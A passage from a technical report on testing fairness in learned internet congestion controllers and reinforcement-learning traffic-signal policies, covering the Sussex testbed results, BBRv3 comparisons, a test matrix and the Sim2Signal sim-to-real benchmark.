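| None (two ordinary flows) | 0.901 | – | – |
| Reward shaping, λ = 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Reward shaping, λ = 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Reward shaping, λ = 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Reward shaping, λ = 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Added state | 0.863 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Loss weight 4,000 | 0.820 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
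| Loss weight 8,000 | 0.873 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss weight 16,000 | 0.832 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Total throughput stayed within about 1% of the original in every case, so the changes moved bandwidth between the flows without wasting it. Mbrice and Liu conclude that moderate reward shaping works best. However, two ordinary Aurora flows scored higher than any of the modified versions. That comparison is uneven because two copies of one policy tend to react alike, while a mixed pair does not. Testing two modified flows together would have given a better comparison. The experiment shows that a penalty of 2 worked better than one of 0.5, but it doesn't show that either penalty made Aurora fairer.

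The score of 0.901 also conflicts with Liao and colleagues' finding that one Aurora flow shut out the rest. Mbrice and Liu suggest that their version learned to back off quickly because they trained it with random losses of up to 5%, but Jay and colleagues had used the same range for the original Aurora. Link speed may matter more, since the flows in *Fair-Aurora* shared about 3.5 Mbps, within Aurora's training range of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, while Liao and colleagues used 80 Mbps.

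Surprisingly, raising λ from 2 to 5 made the modified flow take almost 90% of the bandwidth. Mbrice and Liu think the head start is responsible. A flow that is alone on the link incurs no penalty, so the policy may have learned to speed up sharply at the start and then hold on to the bandwidth when the other flow arrives. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the head start. They also trained each version only once, so an unlucky training run could have had the same effect.

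The penalty may also be poorly designed, because it discourages sending in general and not just taking more than a fair share. The flow estimates the link's capacity from its own sending rate and the fraction of packets that get through. If it loses no packets and the queue is steady, the estimate equals its own throughput. With two flows, the penalty is then λ times half of that throughput, even if the other flow is using most of the link.

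Mbrice and Liu give the same explanation for the poor result with a loss weight of 16,000, but the throughputs don't fit that explanation. The modified flow got less than half the throughput of the ordinary one, so it yielded too much bandwidth. Jain's index doesn't show whether a flow took too much or too little, which is a good reason to report each flow's throughput next to it.

The ranking changed when the other flow ran Cubic. Ordinary Aurora got 9.5 times Cubic's throughput. Reward shaping raised this ratio to 13 and adding state raised it to 11.4, while a loss weight of 8,000 lowered it to 5.2. Mbrice and Liu also measured how much throughput Cubic lost compared with having the link to itself. On average, it lost 24% next to ordinary Aurora and 12% next to the loss-sensitive version, with wide variation between episodes. These drops are much smaller than would be expected from the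 ratios, because Cubic used little of the link even when it was alone. A reward that required equal shares would make Aurora leave capacity idle that Cubic could not use.

### Who waits at a traffic signal

The usual reward for a signal controller is the negative of the number of waiting vehicles, as in the corridor that Song and colleagues simulated. Adding up the queue every second gives the total time vehicles spend waiting, so this reward counts every vehicle, but it ignores how the waiting is divided among them.

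Suppose a main road carries one car every two seconds, and a single car arrives on a side street. The next gap in the main traffic is 90 seconds away. The controller can wait for the gap, or it can stop the main road for 20 seconds, which gives the side street a green after 5 seconds. In the second case, ten cars on the main road wait 20, 18, 16 seconds and so on down to 2. Ignoring the time that cars need to get moving again, the options compare like this:

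| | Total wait (seconds) | Longest wait (seconds) | Sum of squared waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the gap | 90 | 90 | 8,100 |
| Stop the main road | 115 | 20 | 1,565 |

A controller that minimises total waiting keeps the side-street car waiting. If a pedestrian is there instead and the reward covers only vehicles, the controller gets no penalty for holding the main road's green, however long the pedestrian waits. Research simulations often omit pedestrians. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tests policies against goals that the training reward left out, such as safety and fairness, but it too simulates only vehicles.

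Penalising squared waits reverses the choice. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) describes a way to do this without knowing in advance how long a car will wait. Each car adds 1 to the penalty in its first second of waiting, 3 in its second, 5 in its third and so on, so its total is the square of its wait in seconds. A weight sets how much the squared part counts compared with the total. In the paper's simulation of one junction, including squared waits lowered the maximum and 95th-percentile waits.

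A reward can also penalise the longest wait directly. In *DeCoR*, Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) multiplied the longest wait by the queue length, separately for vehicles and pedestrians, and tried harsher penalties on high values. On a simulated campus street, an exponential penalty cut the longest wait by 32% for vehicles and 18% for pedestrians, and reduced total waiting for both. A milder, linear penalty barely changed the longest wait for pedestrians. The stronger penalty helped here, perhaps because the simulator measured everyone's actual wait, whereas the Aurora penalty relied on one flow's estimate of its fair share.

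Designers can also count delayed people instead of vehicles, as *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) does, so that a full bus outweighs several cars. This helps bus passengers and includes pedestrians, but a pedestrian waiting alone still counts as only one person.

These remedies do not depend on learning. In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for accumulated waiting to a model of SCOOT and a similar system, SCATS. Across five simulated junctions in the German town of Esslingen, the typical delay fell from 138 to 129 seconds for drivers from side roads and from 115 to 98 seconds for drivers from the main road, but the gap between the two groups grew from 22 to 31 seconds. This is fairer if the goal is to help those who wait longest, but not if it is to make waits equal. Raeis and Leon-Garcia note that equality alone is a poor goal, because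 waits can be equal and still long.

Average waits can hide a neglected approach to an intersection, so tracking long waits separately helps. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports the 99th-percentile wait and the longest unbroken period in which any approach has an average wait above 60 seconds.

Even a squared penalty does not guarantee everyone a turn. Suppose the person on the side street is a pedestrian who needs the main road stopped for 30 seconds, and the road carries one car per second. The drivers' squared waits add up to 9,455, more than the pedestrian's 8,100, so the controller again holds the green for 90 seconds. Conventional signals handle this with fixed rules. Besides the maximum green, engineers can set what FHWA calls a pedestrian recall. It automatically requests the walk phase whenever a conflicting phase is running,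 which ensures that pedestrians get another turn.

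## Testing a congestion controller against rivals and changing paths

A fairness term in the reward shapes a policy only on the links used in training. Links in service can have longer delays, smaller buffers or senders running different software, so an operator has to measure how the finished controller behaves on them. Mazilu and colleagues at the University of Sussex did this for six controllers, recording 6,270 flows over 404 hours.

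Three of the six controllers (Orca, Sage and Astraea) use policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers ran the versions their designers published. Vivace learns only while it is in use, and Cubic and BBRv3 are the hand-written rivals. The researchers left out Aurora, whose reward ignores other users, because it had done badly against competing flows in their earlier tests.

### The Sussex testbed

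The testbed was an emulation, which runs real sending software over artificial links. One machine hosted the senders, routers and receivers, and added delays and speed limits between them. Most tests used a "dumbbell", in which every flow crosses one shared bottleneck link. The router in front of that link kept a single queue and dropped new packets when it was full.

The buffer held 0.2, 1 or 4 times the bandwidth-delay product (BDP). On a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 100 milliseconds, these buffers add 20, 100 or 400 milliseconds of delay when full. Buffer size therefore affects whether a sender first sees packet loss or rising delay. The smallest buffer starts dropping packets before the delay has risen much, while with the largest, the RTT can reach five times its base value before any packet is lost.

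In the two-flow tests, the first flow ran for 2,000 base RTTs and the second joined a quarter of the way through. The researchers ran each test five times and averaged each flow's goodput over the last 500 RTTs. Goodput is the rate at which useful data arrives, not counting retransmissions. The goodput ratio is one flow's goodput divided by the other's. If the slower flow gets 33 Mbps and the faster one 67 Mbps, the ratio is about 0.5.

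### Flows running the same controller

With equal RTTs on a 100 Mbps link, plain Cubic flows shared bandwidth well except with the largest buffer, where losses are rare and the flows therefore take a long time to even out. Orca's designers expected it to be as fair as the Cubic rule it builds on, but with a buffer of 1 BDP its goodput ratio stayed below 0.5. Orca's policy changes the window at intervals, in larger jumps than the adjustments Cubic makes with every acknowledgement, and the two flows' windows ended up fluctuating around an unequal split.

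Astraea flows shared the link almost equally at base RTTs up to 140 milliseconds, the longest in Astraea's training, and less equally at 160 milliseconds and above. In another test, four Astraea flows started 25 seconds apart on a path with a base RTT of 200 milliseconds. Each quickly settled at a steady rate, but the first kept far more bandwidth than those that joined later. Astraea still made good use of the link's capacity at RTTs beyond its training range, so an operator who tracked only total throughput would not notice the unequal sharing.

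Sage shared bandwidth fairly with buffers of 1 and 4 times the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), but it was erratic at 0.2 BDP, a size missing from its training data. It could also be slow to reach a fair split. In one run with a delay of 80 milliseconds, the flows did not split the bandwidth equally until 110 seconds into the test.

In the largest buffer, BBRv3 had trouble when the second flow started just after the first had paused to measure its RTT. The second flow then found little free bandwidth, ended its start-up phase early and kept an estimate that was too low. Small random differences in start time determined whether this happened, so a single run could have shown either result.

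The ranking changed when the flows had different base RTTs, 20 milliseconds for the first and up to 200 for the second. Astraea was the fairest of the six, even when one flow was outside its training range. It adjusts each flow at fixed time intervals, so a flow with a short RTT does not adjust more often. Vivace adjusts about once per RTT, and its short-RTT flow took most of the link's capacity. Sage was less fair than Cubic when the second flow's RTT exceeded 100 milliseconds, because none of its training recordings included flows with different RTTs.

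BBRv3 favours flows with long RTTs, the opposite of Vivace's bias. With a buffer of 1 BDP, the long-RTT flow kept more data in transit and starved the short-RTT flow. *Promises and Potential of BBRv3* (Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same bias on separate equipment. With RTTs of 160 and 10 milliseconds, two BBRv3 flows scored 0.57 on Jain's index, which corresponds to a split of roughly 93 to 7. Two Cubic flows scored 0.93, or about 64 to 36.

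### Several bottlenecks

Real paths can have more than one congested link. The Sussex group emulated three 100 Mbps links in a row, with one short flow on each and a long flow crossing all three. None of the learned policies had been trained on such a layout.

It isn't obvious what a fair split is here. Giving every flow 50 Mbps is the most equal split and delivers 200 Mbps in total, but each megabit for the long flow takes one from each of the three short flows. A common compromise, called proportional fairness, maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates. If the long flow gets *x* Mbps, this means maximising log *x* + 3 log(100 − *x*), which gives the long flow 25 Mbps and each short flow 75, for a total of 250.

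Cubic, BBRv3 and, within its training range, Astraea came close to the proportional split. Sage came closer to equal shares, though with larger buffers and RTTs of 20 to 60 milliseconds, its long flow got more than the short ones. Vivace achieved neither split. Its long flow joined last and its packets waited in three queues, so it adjusted more slowly than the competing flows and never caught up. Orca's long flow also got less than its proportional share in the smallest buffer.

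### Next to Cubic

The Sussex group also repeated the two-flow tests with one flow running Cubic. The outcome depended heavily on the buffer:

| Controller against one Cubic flow | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Takes almost everything | Depends on which flow starts first | Usually gets less than Cubic |
| Sage | Often takes more, with wide variation | Gives up most of the link | Gives up most of the link |
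| Astraea | Fairly even at most RTTs | Gets less, and almost nothing above 140 ms | Almost nothing above 60 ms |
| Vivace | Gets much less | Gets much less | Gets much less |
| BBRv3 | Takes most of the link | Takes most of the link | Fairer at long RTTs |

Orca's results against Cubic depend on what Orca can observe. In a shallow buffer, Cubic loses packets often and backs off each time, while Orca keeps sending. With a buffer of 1 BDP and a base RTT of 100 milliseconds, an Orca flow that started first had already measured the empty path's RTT and full bandwidth, and it gave up little bandwidth when Cubic arrived. An Orca flow that started second had measured only a congested link, and it shared the bandwidth evenly with Cubic. With a buffer of 4 BDP, an Orca flow that started second got no bandwidth. A test with one fixed starting order would not have shown that the order affects the result.

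Astraea and Vivace lose bandwidth to Cubic because Cubic fills the buffer, and they slow down as the resulting delay grows. Sage learned partly from recordings of delay-based controllers and behaves in much the same way. Mazilu and colleagues call a controller friendly if it takes no more bandwidth than Cubic does. By that definition, a flow that gives up all its bandwidth counts as friendly, even though it would be useless for downloads.

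The group then started one flow of each kind on a link with a base RTT of 30 milliseconds and added several Cubic flows. With the smallest buffer, Orca got close to 100 times the goodput of the average Cubic flow. With five Cubic flows, that would be about 95 Mbps for Orca and less than 1 Mbps for each Cubic flow. Sage's ratio ranged from 1 to 100.

With a buffer of 0.2 BDP, Astraea took at least ten times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow, although it had shared bandwidth fairly evenly in most of the two-flow tests at that buffer size. At a round-trip time of 30 milliseconds, a full buffer of this size adds only 6 milliseconds of delay, which may be too little for Astraea's policy to react to. With a buffer of 1 BDP, Astraea was much less aggressive, as its designers had reported.

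Sage became more aggressive in the larger buffers as the number of Cubic flows grew. It had trained against at most two Cubic flows, and Mazilu and colleagues guess that it had learned to respond to competition by sending more aggressively.

### When the path gets longer

All of these tests held the path constant. In the next test, the researchers ran a single flow for 300 seconds and randomly changed the bandwidth (1 to 100 Mbps) and base RTT (20 to 200 milliseconds) every 10 seconds. Over 50 runs, Cubic used the available bandwidth best, with BBRv3 close behind. Astraea achieved less than half of what was possible, and Sage did worst. When the RTT jumped 140 seconds into one run, Orca's sending rate collapsed.

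Mazilu and colleagues trace much of this to the baseline the controllers use for delay. Astraea and Orca compare the current RTT with the lowest one they have recorded, and treat the difference as a sign of congestion. This works as long as the path stays the same. When RTTs change at random between 20 and 200 milliseconds, the lowest of the first ten values averages about 36 milliseconds, while a typical path has an RTT of 110. A controller that keeps the lowest value therefore infers about 74 milliseconds of queueing delay on a typical path, even with no queue.

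Engineers knew about this problem in the 1990s from TCP Vegas, a hand-written controller that uses delay. Vegas estimates how many of its own packets are waiting in the queue as

window × (1 − lowest RTT / current RTT)

and cuts its window by one packet per round trip if the estimate is above a limit. Mo, La and colleagues (1998), in *Analysis and Comparison of TCP Reno and Vegas*, explain what happens if a router moves the flow to a longer path. Suppose the RTT goes from 20 to 60 milliseconds on a 100 Mbps link, and the limit is three packets. Vegas had a window of 170 packets, which just filled the old path. The new path holds 500, so the window should increase. Instead, the formula gives 170 × (1 − 20/60), or 113 packets in a queue that is in fact empty. Vegas shrinks its window for about ten seconds until only four packets are left, and ends up sending at 0.8 Mbps.

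A shorter path doesn't cause this problem, because the next few packets set a new minimum delay. For longer paths, Mo and colleagues describe a fix in which the sender replaces its baseline delay when even the fastest recent packets are much slower than before. They reason that the sender has backed off by then, so most of the remaining delay must come from the path. That reasoning is less convincing when the sender shares the link with a Cubic flow that keeps the queue full. The sender could then wrongly treat the standing queue as a longer path, raise its baseline and add to the congestion.

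Mazilu, Valentine and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *An Experimental Study of Congestion Control in LEO Satellite Networks*. They emulated paths between cities such as San Diego and New York through low-orbit satellites, whose movement keeps changing the path's length. A single Astraea flow left much of the bandwidth unused on every path, although the queues were almost always empty. Astraea had been trained on many different RTTs, but never on one that changed during a transfer.

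BBRv3 has a milder form of the same weakness, because it discards its lowest RTT after ten seconds, then measures the path again and recovers. Until then, it underestimates the BDP if the RTT has risen. If the RTT rises from 20 to 60 milliseconds, for example, a cap of twice the old BDP limits the flow to about 67% of the link.

LeoCC, a hand-written controller for satellites, avoids the wait because a companion program signals the sender when the path has changed. The sender then drops its old estimates and starts again. LeoCC used all the available bandwidth on every path, but it overshoots at each restart, and it retransmitted more packets than any other controller in the study. It also needs a signal that ordinary routers do not supply.

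The stale baseline probably doesn't explain everything in the random test, because bandwidth changed along with the RTT. When the Sussex group ran a companion test that kept the RTT at 100 milliseconds but varied the bandwidth and added random packet loss, Orca, Sage and Astraea did only slightly better. Orca had also failed to respond when bandwidth increased, and bandwidth changed only by fixed multiples in Sage's training recordings. A tester has to change one condition at a time to tell these causes apart.

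### How a test can hide unfairness

Designers have often tested learned controllers with one flow on one path. Mazilu and colleagues criticise the published tests of Orca and Aurora for relying on this setup. A lone flow finds a suitable rate and then hardly changes it, so the results show how well it fills an empty link. A controller that never yields bandwidth to other flows can get a perfect score. Tests over the real internet may be no better, because the tester often can't tell whether the flow encountered congestion.

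Even a test with several competing flows can mislead if the router uses fair queueing, which gives each flow its own queue and serves the queues in turn. Suppose one sender sends 150 Mbps into a 100 Mbps link and another sends 60 Mbps. With a single shared queue, the router forwards packets roughly in proportion to arrivals, so the senders get about 71 and 29 Mbps. With fair queueing, each gets 50 Mbps, whatever controller it runs. A test on such a link measures the router's fairness and would make Orca look fair.

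Fair queueing may have affected Astraea's published results, in which its flows quickly reached almost equal shares. Mazilu and colleagues could not reproduce such even sharing, and they found fair queueing switched on for the emulated links in the configuration files that Astraea's designers had released. They believe this explains the difference but cannot be certain. Even without fair queueing, Astraea shared bandwidth more evenly than the other controllers in many of their tests.

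Fair queueing matters at the bottleneck but is harmless elsewhere. In *Insights into BBRv3's Performance and Behavior by Experimental Evaluation*, Bless, Lihotzki and Zitterbart used a fair-queueing scheduler on their sending machines, where BBR relies on it to space packets evenly.

Short tests are another source of error. In *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier nine-second experiments and found them too short for the flows to settle, so they ran their own for five minutes. Even five minutes can be barely long enough. When Zeynali and colleagues started a second BBRv3 flow 15 seconds after the first, with a buffer of 16 BDP, the two flows took more than four minutes to reach equal shares. The flows had shared almost perfectly when they started at the same moment.

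### The comparison with BBRv3

Supporters of learned controllers can reply that their hand-written rivals aren't fair either. *BBRv3 in the public Internet* (Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google uses BBRv3 by default for its public traffic, including YouTube. In the group's earlier tests, on a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 100 milliseconds and a buffer of 1 BDP, one BBRv3 flow took 89% of the bandwidth when competing with one Cubic flow. Against five Cubic flows it took 62%, about eight times as much as each of them. When the group turned on explicit congestion notification, BBRv3's share against five Cubic flows could exceed 99%.

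Other measurements are more favorable to BBRv3. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that it got close to its fair share when competing with Cubic in shallow buffers at RTTs of 30 and 40 milliseconds. They attribute the difference from the earlier results to the RTT. After a loss, Cubic needs time to recover its sending rate, and BBRv3 can take over the link in the meantime.

Cubic's formula supports this. With the standard value of 0.4 for C, a lone Cubic flow that fills a 100 Mbps, 100-millisecond path and a buffer of 1 BDP needs about 11 seconds to regain its old window. On the 50 Mbps, 30-millisecond path that Sarpkaya and colleagues used, it needs less than 6. Link speed accounts for part of that difference, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of RTT. However, in the Sussex tests, which kept the speed at 100 Mbps, BBRv3 was also fairer to Cubic at shorter RTTs. Testing on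 either path alone would have led to the wrong general conclusion about BBRv3.

Learned controllers also have advantages. Astraea handled unequal RTTs better than either of the hand-written rules, Cubic and BBRv3, and both Astraea and Sage kept queues short where those two let them grow. All three trained policies tolerated random loss, which radio links can cause without any congestion. At 1% loss, a Cubic flow trying to fill a 100 Mbps path with a 100-millisecond RTT would lose about eight packets in every round trip and keep cutting its window. BBRv3's rate also collapsed, because losses in the test ranged up to 5% and averaged more than the 2% at which it backs off. But Vivace, which has no trained policy, did better in the random-loss test than all three trained policies.

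A sender can't distinguish a packet lost to radio noise from one dropped by a full buffer. Orca keeps sending despite losses, which helps it on a noisy link but probably also helps it starve Cubic of bandwidth when the buffer is shallow.

The reply is enough to rule out a simple standard such as "never take more than Cubic", since BBRv3 would fail it, but it does not show that the harm is acceptable. BBR and Cubic both spread before the internet standards body had reviewed them, so wide use does not prove that either had passed such a test.

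BBRv3's faults are also easier to trace than a neural network's. Bless and colleagues logged its internal variables and found that even a single flow regularly adds a queue worth 0.95 base RTTs. With 32 flows on one link, they switched off two mechanisms, one at a time, and the typical queueing delay fell to 3.7 base RTTs without the first and 2.7 without the second. An engineer can then decide whether to change either mechanism. A neural network has no labelled parts like these, so the usual remedy is to retrain it and run all the tests again.

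### A test matrix

*Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst) is guidance from the internet standards body on judging new congestion controllers. It requires tests with ordinary drop-when-full queues, competing standard controllers, short and long transfers, and path changes, as well as a check for starvation. It also recommends testing paths whose minimum delay varies. The matrix below combines these requirements with the failures described above.

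| Test | What to vary | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies with equal RTTs, the second starting later | Base RTTs of 10, 30, 100 and 200 ms; buffers of 0.2, 1, 4 and 16 BDP | The first flow keeps most of the link, like Astraea at 200 ms |
| Two copies with different RTTs | 20 ms against 40 to 200 ms, each starting first | The short-RTT flow wins, as with Vivace, or the long-RTT one, as with BBRv3 |
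| Three bottlenecks in a row | Buffer size and base RTT | The flow that crosses all three gets almost nothing |
| One flow against one Cubic flow, then one BBRv3 flow | All the RTTs and buffers from the first test, each flow starting first | Either flow starves |
| One flow against 2, 5 and 10 Cubic flows | Buffer size | Its advantage over the average Cubic flow grows with their number, as with Sage |
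| Longer path, constant bandwidth | RTT from 20 to 60 to 200 ms and back | The rate stays low although the queue is empty |
| Changing bandwidth, constant RTT | 10 to 100 Mbps and back | The flow leaves new capacity unused, or is slow to back off |
| Random loss, first alone and then with a Cubic flow | 0, 1, 3 and 5% | The rate collapses, or the flow ignores losses from a full buffer |
| Jitter on one of two flows | 10, 20 and 40 ms | The flow with jitter loses its share |
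| Web pages and a video call beside a long transfer | Traffic recorded on the operator's network | Pages load slowly or the call freezes |
| Routers that mark or drop packets early | Common queue-management schemes, with marking on and off | The controller ignores the marks |
| No acknowledgements at all | Length of the interruption | The sender keeps transmitting at full rate |

Jitter, meaning rapid variation in delay, is easy to overlook. Bless and colleagues added jitter of up to 40 milliseconds to one of two BBRv3 flows on a 1 Gbps link with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, and that flow's share dropped to about 10%.

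An operator should replace the matrix's starting values with the range measured on its own network, and add at least one point beyond each end of the policy's training range. For Astraea, that means an RTT above 140 milliseconds and a link slower than 40 Mbps or faster than 100 Mbps. The ranges in designers' own tests can be too easy. Vivace did well in its designers' tests, with up to 1% random loss and RTTs up to 100 milliseconds, but worse when the Sussex group raised these limits to 5% and 200 milliseconds.

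The first and fourth tests together take about 67 hours on one machine. They cover 16 combinations of RTT and buffer size. Each combination needs one setting for the new controller against a copy of itself, and two settings against each of Cubic and BBRv3, one for each starting order. That makes 80 settings, each run five times for ten minutes.

Duke and Fairhurst set no pass marks, but they ask whether a new controller harms competing flows more than the existing standards do. An operator can measure this by repeating each test with Cubic in place of the new controller. If a Cubic flow gets 48 Mbps next to another Cubic flow but 11 Mbps next to the new controller, the new controller has reduced its throughput by 37 Mbps. If it gets 45 Mbps, the difference is small. The same comparison works for delay and packet loss, and it avoids counting capacity that Cubic would have left idle anyway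 as harm from the new controller. To detect a controller that takes too little capacity, the operator should also compare its goodput with what Cubic gets in its place.

A company that controls every sender in a datacentre can skip some of the rows because, under the guidance, a datacentre controller need not coexist with everything on the internet. The company should still test it against whatever else it runs there. On the open internet, a controller with only laboratory results counts as experimental. Duke and Fairhurst advise against making it the default, and would allow it only where someone is actively measuring its effects and can switch it off.

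## Testing a traffic-signal policy outside its simulator

The Sussex group could run real sending software over an emulated link. Traffic engineers have no equivalent, because nobody can emulate drivers that accurately. A signal policy therefore learns in a traffic simulator and often performs worse outside it, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. Al Rafi and colleagues built the Sim2Signal benchmark to measure this gap one cause at a time.

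### Four gaps between a simulator and a street

The benchmark divides the sim-to-real gap according to the steps of the control loop:

- An observation gap is a difference between the traffic and the measurements that reach the policy. A simulator can supply an exact count of the cars in every lane. A camera that covers only the last 50 metres before the stop line gives the same reading for a queue of 7 cars and a queue of 30.
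- An action gap is a difference between what the policy requests and what the lights do. If a signal displays a countdown to drivers, it can't change until the countdown ends. It may also refuse a request because the current green hasn't reached its minimum length.
- A transition gap means that traffic moves differently. In snow, cars pull away slowly, and a green that normally clears ten cars may clear only six.
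- A reward gap is a difference between what the training reward counts and what the city wants. A policy that learned only to shorten queues has no reason to avoid making drivers brake hard.

### How the benchmark works

A trial on a real junction would mix all four gaps together. Al Rafi and colleagues instead used two simulators, training policies in CityFlow and using SUMO in place of the street. They first adjusted the vehicles in SUMO until each trained policy produced nearly the same average travel time in both simulators, with remaining differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds. Then they changed one thing at a time in SUMO.

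The tests used 33 settings. Sixteen corrupt the measurements with noise, dead detectors, short detection zones or a combination of these. Four delay the lights, five restrict the order of phases, four change how cars drive, and four change the goal. The ten road networks come from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place supplies a single junction and a larger network of up to 16 signals.

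The two base controllers are DQN, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, and PressLight, which builds on MaxPressure. The researchers ran each controller with no correction and with the mitigation methods designed for the gap being tested, 18 methods in all. Some methods estimate what has changed, for example by reconstructing the true number of cars from a noisy reading. Others are meant to make the policy insensitive to the change. The best-known of these is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy can't rely on particular values.

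Every method started from the same trained policy and got at most 300 further simulated hours, no more than 100 of them in SUMO.

### When the lights respond late

In these tests, the delay between the policy's request and the change of lights hurt performance the most. It lasted 20 to 60 seconds, and the policy made a new decision every 10 seconds, so two to six requests were always pending.

A small example shows why this is harmful. Suppose a controller always requests green for the longer queue, and each request takes effect 20 seconds later. Ten cars are waiting on the north–south road, and no more arrive there. The east–west road starts with the green, and one car arrives on it every 5 seconds. On either road, one car leaves every 2 seconds while the light is green.

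| Time (seconds) | North–south queue | East–west queue | Road with green | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | East–west | North–south |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | East–west | North–south |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | North–south | North–south |
| 30 | 5 | 2 | North–south | North–south |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | North–south | East–west |
| 50 | 0 | 6 | North–south | East–west |
| 60 | 0 | 8 | East–west | East–west |

From 40 to 60 seconds, the light stays green for an empty road. A controller that could forecast the queues would predict at 20 seconds that the north–south road will be clear at 40, and would request the change immediately.

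Two of the methods, Delayed-Q and PRLight, forecast the traffic state in which an action will take effect. They removed most of the loss, even though they assumed a 20-second delay when the real one was as long as 60 seconds. Oblivious-Q, which trains with the delay but decides from the current queues instead of a forecast, recovered much less.

The severity of delay partly reflects the values Al Rafi and colleagues chose, since they modelled countdown displays, which many signals don't have. Without a countdown, a signal change is delayed mainly by the clearance time (5.6 seconds in the earlier example) and any remaining minimum green. An operator should measure this delay at its own junctions before treating it as the main risk.

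Restrictions on the order of phases did far less harm. Some settings forbade about 43% of the switches the simulator had allowed. Retraining with varied rules recovered much of the loss, especially when combined with action masking, which removes forbidden choices before the policy selects one.

### Noise, dead detectors and snow

No mitigation worked reliably on the other gaps. The table gives average travel times in seconds for DQN at single junctions. "Best method" is the mitigation that did best in each row, and an operator could not have known in advance which one it would be.

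| Junction and change | In training simulator | No mitigation | Best method | Fixed timing | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, moderate sensor noise | 118 | 1,107 | 130 | 183 | 130 |
| Bullhead City, detection within 100 m only | 118 | 2,333 | 127 | 183 | 123 |
| Bullhead City, half the detectors dead | 118 | 2,499 | 284 | 183 | 972 |
| Tempe, half the detectors dead | 143 | 155 | 233 | 198 | 401 |
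| Cologne, half the detectors dead | 42 | 102 | 213 | 114 | 116 |
| Ingolstadt, half the detectors dead | 30 | 38 | 116 | 54 | 42 |
| Tempe, snow | 143 | 1,179 | 214 | 221 | 307 |

When each detector had a 0.5 probability of failing, the original policy did better than any of the mitigated ones in Tempe, Cologne and Ingolstadt. Mitigation also did harm where the original policy had little wrong with it. With slight sensor noise at the Ingolstadt junction, the least congested of the ten networks, travel time was 40 seconds under the original policy and 108 seconds with domain randomization.

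Across all the observation tests, the method that reconstructed the true reading had the smallest typical loss, smaller than that of methods that taught the policy to ignore the corruption. But when driving conditions changed, estimating the new vehicle behaviour recovered about as much as training on a wide range of behaviours.

The results for dead detectors also depend on which detectors happened to fail. In the benchmark, a dead detector stays dead for the whole simulated hour, and the researchers evaluated each policy without mitigation only once per setting. At four of the five single junctions, DQN without mitigation got identical results at failure rates of 5% and 20%, which suggests that the same detectors failed both times. A different random draw might have disabled the detector on the busiest lane. An operator can avoid this problem by disabling each detector in turn, which takes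 only 12 runs at a junction with 12 detectors.

A dead detector in the benchmark always reports an empty lane, so a controller may never serve that lane. A test should also include the more common fault, a detector that always reports a car, which can lead the controller to give an empty lane a green light.

Randomness in training also makes these results uncertain, because every run used the same random seed and each controller had only one trained policy per network. On the three-junction network in Bullhead City, DQN's travel time was 2,076 seconds when detectors covered 50 metres of road and 386 seconds when they covered 20. Covering less of the road is unlikely to help, so the difference probably comes from quirks of that one policy. At the single junction in Bullhead City, PressLight's travel time was 132 seconds with the same noise that raised DQN's to 1,107. On the three-junction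 network, however, even slight noise raised PressLight's travel time to 2,208 seconds.

### Goals that the simulator doesn't measure

To study the reward gap, Al Rafi and colleagues scored policies on goals weighted mostly toward carbon dioxide, near-collisions or fairness. CityFlow can't calculate the first two. The only feedback a method received on the real goal was a total score at the end of each hour in SUMO.

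One method, reward inference, ran several short trial policies, used their scores to estimate how much each component of the reward counted, and retrained the controller with those estimates. It was the only one of the three methods that improved on the original policy. It can't do worse than the original because it keeps that policy as a candidate and deploys whichever candidate scores best. The other two methods lacked this protection and typically did worse than no mitigation.

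The researchers' first fairness goal compared how many cars from each approach had got through the junction. In gridlock these numbers are nearly equal because hardly any cars move, so a policy that caused gridlock scored better than a fair one until the researchers added a penalty for waiting.

### The demand a controller can serve

The worst figures in the table should be read with caution. Travel times above 1,000 seconds indicate queues that keep growing, so the average depends mostly on how long the simulation runs. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should compare average travel times only at demand levels that every controller in the comparison can serve. They define a controller's capacity region as the set of all demand levels it can serve.

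A simple example is a junction of two one-way roads, where each road can discharge 1,800 cars per hour of green and changing the lights uses up a tenth of the time. Together the roads can discharge 1,620 cars per hour. A controller that divides the green freely can serve any combination of traffic up to that total, but a fixed plan that gives each road half the green can serve at most 810 cars per hour on either. If 1,000 cars per hour arrive on one road and 500 on the other, the freely dividing controller can serve them all. Under the fixed plan, the queue on the busier road grows by 190 cars every hour, although the junction has capacity to spare. A car joining that queue waits about 14 minutes after one hour and 28 minutes after two. If 900 and 800 cars per hour arrive, the total exceeds the junction's capacity and queues grow under any controller.

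Song and colleagues mapped these regions for three simulated junctions in a row. They varied demand along the corridor and on the side roads, and let unserved cars collect in an unlimited queue at each entrance to see whether the queue kept growing. They compared MaxPressure with three learned controllers: one that controlled all the junctions using complete information, one with a separate policy for each junction, and one that used the same policy at every junction. They had trained all three at a single demand level, 700 cars per hour from each direction, which was close to the most MaxPressure could handle.

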